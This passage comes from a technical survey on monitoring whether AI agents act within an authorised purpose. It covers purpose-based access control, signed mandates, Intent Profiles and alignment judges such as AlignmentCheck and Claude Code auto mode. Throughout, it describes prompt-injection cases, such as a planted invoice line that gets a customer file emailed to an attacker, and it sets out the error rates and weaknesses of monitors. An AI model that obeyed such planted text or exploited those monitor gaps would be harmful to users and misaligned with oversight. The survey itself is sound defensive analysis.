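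Each participant read four versions of a story about a hospital case worker who shares a patient's record with an outside specialist. The hospital's rule allowed sharing only for the purpose of treating the patient. The versions differed in whether the case worker's only goal was treatment or cutting costs, and in whether the specialist succeeded in treating the patient.

| Goal of the plan | Treatment worked | "The rule was obeyed" | "The rule was not obeyed" |
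|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Yes | 182 (97%) | 3 (2%) |
| Treatment | No | 177 (95%) | 8 (4%) |
| Cutting costs | Yes | 45 (24%) | 133 (71%) |
| Cutting costs | No | 31 (17%) | 147 (79%) |

The remaining participants answered "I don't know". The plan evidently affected answers far more than the outcome did, although success changed a few people's answers in the cost-cutting scenarios, a statistically significant difference.

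The survey may somewhat overstate how closely people tie purpose to planning. Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that the stories mentioned plans explicitly, and participants also had to say what the plan's goal was before they judged whether the case worker had obeyed the rule. Both could well have made them think about planning. The results are still good evidence of what people mean by "purpose". More importantly for monitoring, most participants based their answers on what the case worker was planning, which the story told them. An auditor with only a log doesn't have that information.

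### Uses that leave no action, and checks made in advance

An agent may read data for a proper purpose and also use it for something else. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2013), in *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, extend the planning account to this problem. In their example, an advertising network promises not to use a visitor's gender for marketing, but it looks up a record that includes gender. One advertisement is worth 9 when shown to a woman and 3 when shown to a man, another has those values reversed, and a third is worth 7 for everyone. If half of the visitors are women, a network that ignored gender would expect 6 from either of the first two and would show everyone the third. Showing women one advertisement and men another is therefore evidence that the network used gender.

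Tschantz and colleagues distinguish a "cognitive" standard of compliance, which requires the network to leave gender out of its planning, from a "behaviorist" one, which requires only that it act as if it had. Their audit checks the behaviorist standard because an auditor cannot observe the planning. Checking behaviour would be enough for many company rules, since an agent that does everything a compliant agent would do causes little trouble, whatever its reasons. It isn't enough for the planted line, where the incomplete log makes the agent's behaviour look compliant even though the file has gone to a mailbox that an attacker controls.

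An audit also happens only after the email has been sent. De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise (2015), in *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies*, keep the idea that purposes belong to plans but write the plan in advance as a workflow, so that software can check each step before it happens. In their example, a job-hunting company can read a student's academic transcripts only after an interview and only if the student has agreed. Before allowing a step, the monitor also checks that authorised people can still complete the workflow. That problem is computationally hard (NP-hard) even if the workflow has only one rule requiring different people to do two of its tasks. The method suits procedures that a company can lay out beforehand, but much of an agent's appeal is that it works out the steps itself.

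### Why behaviour does not fix a goal

Sending the full file could count against the audit purpose only because the planning audit treats the agent as a perfect planner. Without that assumption, the email under the first set of values could come from an agent pursuing marketing competently or from one pursuing the audit clumsily.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this ambiguity is general. They describe an agent by a reward function *R*, which is what it wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all its biases and mistakes. A policy π specifies what the agent does in every possible state, and a pair (*p*, *R*) explains that behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward *R*, there is a planner *p* with *p*(*R*) = π, because *p*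 can be the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Collecting more logs doesn't resolve the ambiguity, since the theorem holds even if the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every state.

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out silly ones like this planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and they find that some silly explanations are among the simplest. In one, the agent wants nothing and just behaves as π dictates. In another, it gets a reward of 1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else, so it always wants exactly what it does. A third reverses the second, so the agent dislikes everything it does and always picks the action it likes least. Any explanation has to contain enough information to produce π, and each of these takes barely more code than π itself.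 For any sensible pair (*p*, *R*), there is also a pair (−*p*, −*R*) of about the same length, in which the agent wants the opposite and pursues it backwards.

An explanation's length depends on the programming language it is written in, and one could rig a language to favour the right answer, so the result holds only for languages that express a few basic operations briefly. The claim that reasonable explanations are longer than the silly ones is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with arguments about how intricate human biases are. They wrote about human preferences, but nothing in the first theorem depends on the agent being human.

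### Assumptions that make inference possible

People do infer each other's goals, often correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and no amount of observation can supply them. Perfect planning is one such assumption. A weaker one, common in research on inferring rewards, is that an agent usually picks better actions but sometimes slips:

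P(*a* | *R*) = exp(β*R*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*R*(*a*′))

The sum is over all available actions *a*′, and a higher β means a more competent agent. With the first set of values for the customer file, the formula gives the following probabilities that the agent sends the full file.

| Competence | If planning for the audit | If planning for marketing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 43% | 67% | 1.6 |
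| β = 1 | 4.7% | 99.9% | 21 |
| Perfect planner | 0% | 100% | Unlimited |

If a perfect planner sends the full file, its purpose is not the audit. If an agent with β = 1 sends it, that is fairly strong evidence that the purpose is marketing, though well below the ratio of 99 that automatic blocking needed in the example of the 1,000 emails. If a clumsy agent sends it, that is almost no evidence, because a clumsy agent often sends the wrong thing whatever its purpose.

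Errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones. Suppose the assistant's email tool can attach only whole workbooks, so the assistant sends the full file every time. A monitor that treats each email as a separate random slip, with β = 1, will multiply the odds by 21 for each email. After ten emails, it will favour marketing by more than ten trillion to one because of a limitation in the tool. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work showing that repeated mistakes throw off this kind of inference in people too. A developer could fix the monitor by removing "send totals" from the list of available actions, but only if she knew about the limitation.

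The agent's internal workings may also provide evidence of its purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand. She calls his bet, either because she wants the money and her cards will probably win, or because she wants to please Bob by losing and his confidence suggests that he has an even better hand. If Alice were a program, one version would calculate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below half. Reading the code would show which motive she had, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest. That condition is hard to meet for a language model, because its weights have no names.

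A monitor for a company's agent has an easier task than the observer in the theorem, because it only has to decide whether a call fits an authorised purpose, not recover all of the agent's goals. The company can also tell the monitor what that purpose is, and testing can show how competent the agent is at ordinary tasks. These facts narrow the possibilities a great deal, but they come from outside the log.

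### Judging the flow, or the agent's reasons

Contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, defines proper conduct without referring to anyone's goal. A flow of information is proper if five features fit the norms of the setting: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions under which it travels. For the accountant's email, these are the company, the accountant, the customers, their contact details and revenue, and perhaps a duty of confidentiality.

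This explains what is wrong with the planted-line email even though the address is correct. The real recipient is whoever controls the accountant's mailbox, and no norm entitles that person to the file. The totals-only email might be acceptable if the norms let accountants have customer records in general. If the norms allow this only for reconciling revenue, purpose is again one of the conditions, and somebody has to check it. The same problem arises in *Privacy through Accountability*, which formalises the whole HIPAA Privacy Rule in a logic of privacy based on Nissenbaum's theory. Its algorithm automatically checks conditions such as timing against audit logs, but returns the clauses about purposes and beliefs for someone to check by other means.

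*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) defines the agent's own intention instead. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if bringing it about is what made the agent's action better than some alternative. The test is whether that alternative would be at least as good if the outcome were guaranteed whatever the agent did.

In the totals-only history, the agent might gain 9 if the accountant gets the totals, gain nothing if she gets the customers' contact details, and lose 1 for the effort of sending an email. Sending the full file then scores 8 and doing nothing scores 0. If the totals were certain to reach her anyway, doing nothing would score 9 and beat sending the file, so the agent intends her to have the totals. If only the contact details were certain to reach her, doing nothing would still score 0 and the agent would still send the file. Disclosing the contact details is therefore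 a side effect, which fits the idea of overreach well.

The definition does not distinguish the plain request from the planted line, because the agent intends the accountant to have the file in both cases. Applying it also requires knowing what the agent would have done in other circumstances, which a log of one run does not record. A developer can sometimes find this out by rerunning the agent with part of the situation changed.

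### Intent-to-execution integrity

Qu and colleagues compare an agent to a compiler, which turns a program into machine instructions and is correct only if those instructions do what the program specifies. An agent's execution should likewise preserve the user's intent, which they say requires four properties. These properties concern the whole path from the user's words to the running software.

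- Instruction integrity. Every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user, or to content that the user told the agent to follow.
- Data flow integrity. The system marks sensitive data when the agent reads it, keeps the mark across sessions, and blocks any call whose arguments would carry it to an unauthorised destination.
- Judgment integrity. Irrelevant material that an attacker adds to the data doesn't change the agent's decision.
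- Tool integrity. Each skill, plugin or script does only what its interface declares. An image generator that secretly copies the user's access keys fails this.

The debugging report that went to the right teammate but contained credentials violated data flow integrity. Qu and colleagues note that such violations can happen even when every call fits the user's intent. In another of their examples, an agent stores one user's private budget in its memory and includes it in an answer to a different user in a later session.

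They state judgment integrity as an equation:

*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

*J* is the agent's decision, *q* is the user's request, *d* is the outside data the agent has to read, and δ is any addition that wouldn't change a correct reasoner's answer. For example, if a paper includes a line calling itself the best in its field, the agent should give it the same review as it would without that line.

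Qu and colleagues argue that the four properties are jointly sufficient because they cover every stage an attacker could corrupt. At each step, they say, an agent reasons, constructs a call or executes one. Judgment integrity prevents an attacker from corrupting the reasoning. During construction, instruction integrity prevents the attacker from getting the agent to choose the wrong call, and data flow integrity prevents the attacker from getting it to fill the call with the wrong data. Tool integrity prevents the attacker from corrupting the execution.

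This is a reasonable argument about attacks, though it lists cases and is not a formal proof. It doesn't show that the four properties guarantee what the user intended, because Qu and colleagues define a mis-execution as a departure from the user's intent "due to attacks". In the totals-only email example, the agent can satisfy all four properties and still send much more than the manager asked for. It was acting on her instruction, the accountant may receive customer records, nobody tampered with the data and the email tool worked as documented. An agent that attaches the full file every time also satisfies the equation for judgment integrity, because it is consistent. Qu and colleagues also describe judgment integrity in words, as requiring decisions to follow from "user-aligned objectives", and on a generous reading that would rule out overreach. But then the property assumes that the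 agent's objectives match the user's, which is what a monitor needs a way to check.

The forbidden request also satisfies all four properties, unless somebody has entered the company's ban among the rules that data flow integrity enforces.

Qu and colleagues present the four properties as an ideal to measure defences against. None of the 11 systems they assessed meets all four. They rate CaMeL, which tracks where data came from, as fully enforcing instruction and data flow integrity, but they rate no system as fully enforcing judgment integrity. An agent often has to read untrusted material to make a decision, so a developer can't simply keep that material away from its reasoning.

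## Stating the authorised purpose in advance

A monitor can decide whether the email to the accountant was proper only if somebody has already written down what the assistant may do and why. A database administrator can attach that statement to the data, the user can approve it as part of a credential, or the company can put it in a profile of the agent. Because these statements come from different people, a monitor can use them to detect different ways the email could have come about.

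### Purposes attached to the data

Byun and Li, in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, give each item of data a set of allowed purposes and a set of prohibited ones. Every query has to declare a purpose, as in `SELECT name FROM customer FOR marketing`. The purposes form a tree, because a general purpose such as marketing includes narrower ones. The finance manager's company might use this one:

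```
General
├─ Accounting
│  ├─ Revenue check
│  └─ Invoice tracing
└─ Marketing
   ├─ Own offers
   └─ Partner offers
```

If *A* is the allowed set and *B* the prohibited set, the purposes that pass are

*A*↓ − *B*↕

where ↓ adds everything below a purpose in the tree, and ↕ adds everything below and above it. The query succeeds only if its declared purpose is in the result. Removing the purposes above a prohibited one may look odd, but a query for "Marketing" could include partner offers, so a ban on partner offers has to stop it too.

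| Data | Allowed | Prohibited | Purposes that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly totals | General | Partner offers | Accounting, Revenue check, Invoice tracing, Own offers |
| Customer rows | Accounting | Revenue check | Invoice tracing |

If the company kept its figures in a database with these labels, the labels could prevent the totals-only email. An assistant that declares "Revenue check" can read the totals but not the customer rows, and declaring "Accounting" doesn't give it access to the rows either. Byun and Li let an administrator label a whole table, a column, a row or a single cell, so she can separate totals from customer records even within one table.

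The labels offer much less protection against the planted line. The attacker can write that the file is for tracing invoices, the assistant declares that purpose, and the database returns the rows. The database relies on the requester to state the purpose truthfully, which Byun and Li acknowledge takes complete trust in the users. They therefore restrict which purposes each role may declare, sometimes with further conditions. In their example, only e-marketing staff assigned to service updates can declare that purpose, and only between 9 am and 5 pm. This would stop a warehouse clerk from claiming to do marketing. But the assistant traces invoices on some days and checks revenue on others, so its role has to include both purposes, and the database can't determine which one is the real purpose today.

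Byun and Li considered two ways to avoid asking for the purpose. An administrator could register each application with a fixed purpose, but they ruled this out for complex applications that use data for several purposes. A general assistant fits that description well. The system could also infer the purpose from context, for example when a shipping employee looks up an address in the shipping application during business hours. They thought this might be difficult to do both accurately and efficiently.

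Their model also covers only access to the database, and they explicitly set aside where information flows afterwards. Once the assistant has read the customer rows for invoice tracing, nothing in the model stops it from pasting them into an email for another purpose.

### Purpose limitation and purpose codes

Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) similarly requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it later in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. If the company collected its customers' contact details for billing, its lawyers would have to consider whether using them for an outside audit is compatible, including how closely the two purposes are linked and how the transfer could affect the customers. This requirement gives the company a reason to write its purposes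 down, but the lawyers would be judging a kind of processing, which doesn't give a monitor a test for an individual email.

The wording of the purpose also matters. De Masellis and colleagues give the example of a company that collects email addresses for "communication". That purpose would let the company send both bills and advertising, although most customers would accept only the bills. A purpose tree helps if it splits "communication" into narrower purposes, but the narrowest ones still need definitions.

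Health-record systems use standard purpose-of-use codes published by the standards body HL7, such as TREAT for treatment, HPAYMT for payment and HRESCH for research. A system that requests a record can attach a code, and the system that holds the record can apply the matching rules. Shared codes help two hospitals interpret a request in the same way. But the requester picks the code, so the physician who referred patients to his own practice for the fee could have attached TREAT every time.

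### Binding the statement to a credential

A credential can let someone other than the assistant state the purpose of a transfer. If the manager approves a description of the transfer before the assistant opens any invoices, text planted in an invoice cannot change what she approved.

OAuth, a widely used standard, lets an application act on someone's account with a limited access token instead of a password. Its original "scope" parameter suits broad permissions such as reading a profile. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, add a structured field for narrower ones, such as transferring 45 euros to a particular merchant. A request for the accountant's email might look like this:

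```json
{
  "type": "file_transfer",
  "actions": ["send"],
  "identifier": "customers_q3.xlsx",
  "recipient": "accountant@ledger.example",
  "purpose": "invoice_tracing"
}
```

The authorization server uses these details to request the manager's consent, then issues a token tied to what she approved. The mail service can refuse an email with a different file or recipient. The standard defines common fields for location, actions, kinds of data, a specific resource and level of privilege, but none for purpose. Whoever designs the mail service's interface would have to add "recipient" and "purpose", since the authorization server must reject unknown fields. The service could then compare "invoice_tracing" with the label on the file, but it couldn't check whether anyone was tracing invoices.

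Several Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) circulates without necessarily endorsing, build on OAuth for agents. In *OAuth Mission* (2026), an application submits a description of a task. The server derives detailed permissions from it and binds both the task and the permissions to a person's approval. Every token issued for that task then carries a "mission" claim, and the server can stop issuing tokens when the mission's status changes. An auditor could trace each call back to an approved task, which she can't do with unlinked tokens. Liu and Xue's *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026) combines several OAuth extensions, including one for evidence of the user's consent. *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (2026), which added claims about an agent's identity and task context, has expired.

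The IETF's *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026) defines a token for one specific operation and describes the token as cryptographically verifying user intent. The request for that token contains a structured proposal of what to do but not the user's original words, so an auditor with only the request and the token cannot compare the proposal with what the manager typed. If she typed "send our accountant the Q3 totals" and the proposal names the whole customer file, the cryptographic check will still pass.

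### Signed mandates for payments

Payments have the most developed version of this idea. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and work on it continues at the FIDO Alliance, an authentication industry body. One of AP2's stated principles is "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action".

In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a shopping agent fills a basket, and the merchant returns a signed record of it. The agent then writes a purchase mandate and a payment mandate. A "trusted surface", a screen that must not use a language model, shows both mandates to the user and obtains her signature. The merchant checks that the purchase mandate matches the basket it signed, and the credential provider, which supplies the payment details, verifies the payment mandate.

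If the user won't be there at checkout, she signs "open" mandates that contain limits and the agent's public key, which prevents any other agent from using them. The agent later completes "closed" mandates for a particular basket and signs them with its own key. The limits in the table come from AP2's *Checkout Mandate* and *Payment Mandate*.

| Mandate | Main signed content | Signer | Verifier |
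|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Allowed merchants and items, agent's public key | User | Merchant |
| Open payment | Allowed payees and payment methods, amount range, budget, agent's public key | User | Credential provider, card network, payment processor |
| Closed checkout | Hash of the merchant's signed basket | User if present, otherwise agent | Merchant |
| Closed payment | Amount, tied to that basket by a hash | User if present, otherwise agent | Credential provider, card network, payment processor |

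AP2 also accepts an agent provider on a trusted list in place of the user's own credential. The verifier then has to rely on the provider to have obtained the user's approval.

Suppose the manager approves up to €200 for printer toner from either of two shops. A line planted on one shop's product page gets the agent to pay €190 for a cartridge that the same shop sells for €60. Every check passes because the merchant, item and amount are all within her limits. The mandate usefully limits the damage by stopping the attacker from taking €2,000 or sending the money to a third party, but the valid signature is not evidence that she wanted this purchase.

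The agent also writes the text that the user signs. AP2 does not specify how the agent works out what she wants, so any misunderstanding goes into the mandate, and she has to notice it on the screen. Unless someone has stolen her key, her signature proves that she approved the wording. On disputes, the specification states only that verified mandates can serve as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw.

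A similar mandate for files would tell some of the accountant's emails apart. In the planted-line history, the manager has signed nothing that covers the customer file, so the mail server refuses to send it. But if she signed an open mandate at the start of the quarter that lets the assistant send the accountant any customer file until the end of October, the planted line can still get the file sent. In the totals-only history, the outcome depends on whether she notices that the screen shows "customers_q3.xlsx" and not "Q3 totals". In the forbidden request, she signs, and the mandate accurately records her approval of something the company prohibits.

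### Microsoft's Intent Profile

The rule she forgot has to come from the company. Copty and colleagues collect such rules in the agent's Intent Profile. They write the trusted sources as

*Z* = (*O*, *R*, *D*), with *O* ≻ *R* ≻ *D*

where *O* is organisational intent, meaning policies, legal obligations and security rules. *R* is role intent, meaning the responsibilities and limits of the job the agent does. *D* is developer intent, which the agent's instructions, tools and expected workflows express. The order is the ranking from earlier, in which a lower source can fill gaps but not override a higher one. A language model reads the three sources and extracts a profile *P* with five parts. The right-hand column shows what they might contain for the manager's assistant if its company has the ban from the forbidden request.

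| Part | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Mission, expected outcomes, criteria for success | Help the finance team with invoices and quarterly reporting |
| Function | Workflows and tasks the agent may perform | Enter invoices, prepare figures, write to the accountant |
| Tools | Permitted tools and conditions on their use | Email attachments only to people in the address book |
| Data | Permitted sources, sensitivity, purposes of use | Use customer records only to reconcile revenue |
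| Boundary | Prohibited behaviour, when to refuse or escalate | Refuse to send customer-level records to outside firms |

Let *aₜ* be what the agent does at step *t*, *hₜ* the context in which it does so, and τ the whole run. The function *C*(*aₜ*, *hₜ*, *P*) is 1 if the step is consistent with the profile and 0 if it isn't. Then

Preserve(τ, *P*) ⇔ *C*(*aₜ*, *hₜ*, *P*) = 1 for every step *t*

Drift(τ, *P*) ⇔ *C*(*aₜ*, *hₜ*, *P*) = 0 for at least one step *t*

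A run drifts if the assistant takes even one bad step. A bad request alone isn't drift, so if the assistant reads the planted line and ignores it, the run preserves intent. These formulas define the goal but don't give a way to compute *C*. Copty and colleagues approximate it with language models, which can be wrong.

They also sort requests into four classes. A request that explicitly aims to break security is malicious. One that deliberately repurposes the agent without that aim is abusive. An innocent request that falls outside the agent's job is out of scope, and everything else is benign. Asking the finance assistant to plan a holiday would be out of scope, but the same request would be benign for a travel assistant.

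### How well the profile sorted requests

To test this, Copty and colleagues needed requests whose correct class depends on the agent. An ordinary program first set each sample's agent, action, class and difficulty, and GPT-5.4 then wrote policies, configurations and conversations to fit. This order prevented GPT-5.4 from choosing the labels. Of 1,000 samples, 11 failed automatic checks and another model, MAI-Thinking-1, rejected 102 that didn't match the program's plan, which left 887 samples for 35 agents. People reviewed 100 of these and found 98 correctly labelled.

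DeepSeek-V4-Pro then classified the samples under three conditions: with the conversation alone, with the conversation and the raw policies and configuration, and with the conversation and the extracted profile. The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of requests put in a class that belonged there) and recall (the share of requests in that class that were found), and is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the four classes.

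| Information | Macro-F1 | Malicious | Abusive | Out of scope | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 43% | 41% | 70% | 2% | 60% |
| With raw policies and configuration | 45% | 50% | 57% | 8% | 64% |
| With Intent Profile | 79% | 72% | 86% | 76% | 82% |

The gain over the raw policies was 34 points, with a 95% interval of 29.5 to 39.0 points from resampling the agents. Most of the improvement on out-of-scope requests came from samples that the classifier had previously labelled benign.

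The cause of the gain is less certain. The profile was made entirely from the raw policies, so it arranged the facts more clearly but added none. An out-of-scope score of 8% is remarkably low for a capable model with the policies in its context, and instructions to list the agent's limits before classifying might have closed much of the gap. The test also suits the method, because the program that planned the samples described each agent by purpose, workflow and permitted capabilities, much as the profile does. MAI-Thinking-1, which filtered out unclear samples, also appears to have written the profiles. DeepSeek was chosen as the classifier to avoid this kind of overlap with the model that wrote the samples. The gain could well be smaller on a real company's policies, which aren't written to a plan, though none of these concerns makes the result wrong.

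Copty and colleagues also used the profile to rewrite or block incoming content before the agent acted on it. They counted an outcome as right if the agent fully refused a malicious request or fully completed a benign one. Averaged over the classes, the rate of right outcomes rose from 69% with no protection to 85%, compared with 78% for an existing filter called DataFilter. The profile did no better than DataFilter on malicious requests, at 66% each, and the share of benign requests completed fell from 97% to 91%. Adding the profile to the agent's instructions reached 83%, slightly ahead of two simpler methods at 81% and 80%. A model simulated the agent's responses in all these tests, so no agent sent or deleted anything.

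### What the AgentDojo runs add

The more independent evidence comes from AgentDojo, which has its own tasks and scoring. Copty and colleagues ran an undefended GPT-4o agent and obtained 10,536 usable runs. Attacks achieved the attacker's goal in 2,480 of these runs and failed in 7,959. The other 97 had no attack. Four monitors, also built on GPT-4o, then scored each completed run for signs that the agent had been diverted.

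The main measure was AUROC, the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen successful attack a higher score than a randomly chosen other run. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The monitor reached 0.949 with the profile, 0.897 with the raw configuration, and 0.843 with the run alone. AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor that compares the agent's actions with the user's request, reached 0.909.

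But a company has to choose a score above which it acts, and the order changes at the fixed threshold of 0.5. The last two columns are approximations derived from the published precision and recall.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck | 95.9% | 91.2% | 93.5% | 218 | 97 |
| With Intent Profile | 75.9% | 93.3% | 83.8% | 166 | 735 |

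At this threshold, the profile caught about 50 more attacks but raised more than 600 extra false alarms. Its higher AUROC comes from its performance at other thresholds. AlignmentCheck's recall and false alarms at this threshold imply an AUROC of at least about 0.90. Its actual AUROC is only 0.909, so the attacks it missed must have scored below roughly nine in ten of the other runs. Lowering its threshold to catch them would flag nearly every run. The profile might be the better choice for a company that has to find more than 91% of attacks and can review many alerts, whereas AlignmentCheck looks better for automatic blocking at the threshold tested.

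AlignmentCheck flagged successful attacks about 76 times as often as other runs, and the profile monitor about 10 times as often. Both fall short of the ratio above 99 that automatic blocking needed in the example of the 1,000 emails. The ratios could be better for ordinary work, since nearly all the "other runs" were failed attacks, which still contain suspicious text. But the 97 runs without an attack are too few to find out, because a monitor that raised no false alarms on them could still have a false-positive rate of about 3%.

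The profile in this experiment described the agent's purpose, but it also included limits on trusting tool outputs and rules about where a call's arguments may come from. These warnings against prompt injection would help almost any agent, and the experiment doesn't distinguish their effect from that of the role description. Testing a profile with only the warnings would separate the two effects.

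### When the policies are incomplete or conflict

Copty and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the policies, but not that the policies are complete or consistent. Some of their test agents had configurations that left out constraints set by the organisation, so the extraction model had to recover them from the policy text. That text was a short summary, and the model received all of it. A real company's rules are spread over manuals, contracts and access lists, and some exist only as a restriction on one document, such as the headcount plan that HR had restricted in the Atlassian example. The model can't include such a restriction in the profile unless it receives it.

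The order *O* ≻ *R* ≻ *D* resolves clear contradictions between levels, but not contradictions between two organisational policies. Applying it also requires distinguishing a contradiction from a refinement. Suppose the organisation's policy allows sharing customer data "only where necessary" and the role description requires sending the accountant the customer file each quarter. That requirement may specify what counts as necessary, or it may violate the policy. The extraction model has to classify it as one or the other, and every later check depends on that classification.

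Profiles can also go out of date. Extraction is the resource-intensive step, so the proposal is to run it once per agent and repeat it when the configuration or policies change. If the compliance department adds its ban on Monday and nobody reruns the extraction until Friday, the monitor will approve the forbidden request until then.

### A role is not a request

Even a complete and current profile can't distinguish the totals-only email from the plain request, because it describes the agent's job, which stays the same from one conversation to the next. The monitor may receive the manager's message along with the profile, but it checks the email against the profile, where the difference between "file" and "totals" doesn't matter.

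A developer could add the rule "Send only what the user asked for" to the profile. That would catch the totals-only email if the monitor applied the rule correctly. But to apply it, the monitor has to read the manager's message, infer what she wanted and compare that with the call.

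## Judging each call against the user's request with a second model

Several companies give that comparison to an alignment judge, a second language model that decides whether a proposed call fits the user's request. The software around the agent holds the call back and sends the judge the request and the call. For the totals-only email, the judge might receive this:

```
Request:        "Send our accountant the Q3 totals."
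Proposed call:  send_email
                to: accountant@ledger.example
                attachments: customers_q3.xlsx
Question:       Did the user authorise this call?
```

If the judge answers yes, the software sends the email. If it answers no, the software drops the call and usually returns a reason, so the agent can try again with just the totals.

A judge that made no mistakes would sort three of the accountant's four emails correctly. It would allow the plain request and block the totals-only and planted-line emails, but it would wrongly allow the forbidden request, because the company's rule isn't in the manager's message. Real judges also make mistakes, which depend on the question they are asked and how much of the conversation they receive.

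### Whether the call helps with the task

An early design dates from December 2024, when Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, proposed checking that everything an agent does serves its user's goals. Their system uses a language model to extract the instructions in the user's messages, which become a list of tasks. It then extracts the instructions in everything else, including the agent's plans, its tool calls and the text that tools return. For each of these instructions *e*, the model scores how much it contributes to each task *t*, and the system adds up the scores:

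*C*(*e*) = Σ *c*(*e*, *t*)

Each score *c* lies between 0 and 1. If the user wants to book a meeting room, looking up free rooms scores high. If the user wants to share a budget, searching recent files for it gets a moderate score, because the search may fail. When a call's total is zero, Task Shield stops it, warns the agent and reminds it of the user's tasks.

On AgentDojo with a GPT-4o agent, Task Shield cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 47.69% to 2.07%. It also raised the share of users' tasks that the agent completed while under attack from 50.08% to 69.79%. Jia and colleagues ran one trial per task, on one benchmark and one family of models, which is now old.

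Contribution is a good test for the planted line, because the email doesn't help with the manager's task. It works poorly when the request is for a totals-only email, because the workbook contains the totals and sending the workbook will score well above zero. A long conversation makes the test even easier to pass, because each extra task can raise the score and none can lower it.

### How much of the conversation to show the judge

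AlignmentCheck, the monitor that did well against the Intent Profile at a fixed threshold, comes from Meta. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes it as comparing the user's stated objective with the agent's whole run so far, including the reasoning the agent writes between calls. That reasoning can reveal a diversion early. In the paper's example, a travel-planning agent starts to summarise its user's chat history after reading a poisoned review site. AlignmentCheck can halt the agent at that point, before it sends the summary anywhere.

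Meta tested AlignmentCheck on 600 scenarios of its own, half of them with planted instructions. It caught over 80% of the diversions, with a false-positive rate below 4%. On AgentDojo, it cut the share of successful attacks from 17.6% to 2.9%, but the share of completed tasks also fell, from 47.7% to 43.1%. This means AlignmentCheck wrongly flagged about one in ten of the honest runs that would have succeeded, well above the 4% in Meta's own test. The AgentDojo figures also come from replaying stored runs, and Chennabasappa and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if AlignmentCheck flagged the run at any point, even if the agent had already sent the email.

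Judges are language models themselves, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who adapts to a judge may be able to mislead it. One way to reduce this risk is to keep untrusted text away from the judge, as Google does in Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes the User Alignment Critic, a separate Gemini model that checks each action after the main model has planned it. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page can't reach it directly. It can approve the action, or veto it and give the planning model feedback. If the plans keep failing, the planning model can hand control back to the user. Chrome separately limits which websites the agent may use for a task.

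In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) presents the same critic to business customers, alongside DLP rules that Chrome applies to both employees and agents. Neither Google post gives an error rate or lists the metadata that the critic receives. This metadata matters in cases like the debugging report with the added credentials, because a critic that didn't receive the body of the email would have no basis for rejecting the call.

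### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic has published much more about its own judge. Claude Code, its coding agent, originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026 the company introduced auto mode, which gives most of those decisions to a model. Anthropic describes a proposed call as passing through up to four steps:

1. Allowlists. Claude Code runs calls that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, and calls that the user has specifically allowed. It suspends any user rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because such a rule would let the most dangerous commands skip the judge.
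2. Project files. Edits inside the project folder go ahead, on the grounds that the user can review them through version control.
3. Fast filter. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, goes to the judge, which at launch ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It gives a one-word answer and has instructions to block when in doubt.
4. Reasoning. If the filter flags a call, the judge receives the same input again, this time with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding.

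An email sent through a connected mail service would reach the filter. The judge's instructions include which servers and services the user trusts, more than twenty rules about what to block, and a short list of exceptions. Willison (2026) quotes some of the defaults in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. For example, the agent may install software packages already on the project's list, unless it has changed that list during the session. The rules apply to what a command would do, however the agent words it, so if the agent writes a script and runs it, the judge has to evaluate the script.

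The judge also applies a stricter test than Task Shield does. The user must have authorised the action, and relevance to her goal is not enough. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until she approves it, so the judge should block the totals-only email.

An agent whose call is blocked receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user.

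One agent can also delegate part of a job to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instructions where a user's message would normally be, so everything in them looks authorised to the judge. Auto mode therefore runs the judge on the delegation itself, when it can still compare the instructions with what the user actually wrote.

### What the judge does not receive

Claude Code gives the judge only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's prose and the results of those calls.

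Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot argue the judge into a bad decision, but this leaves the judge with only one side of the conversation. If the agent asks in ordinary text, "Shall I send the whole customer file?" and the manager types "yes", the judge receives the "yes" without the question.

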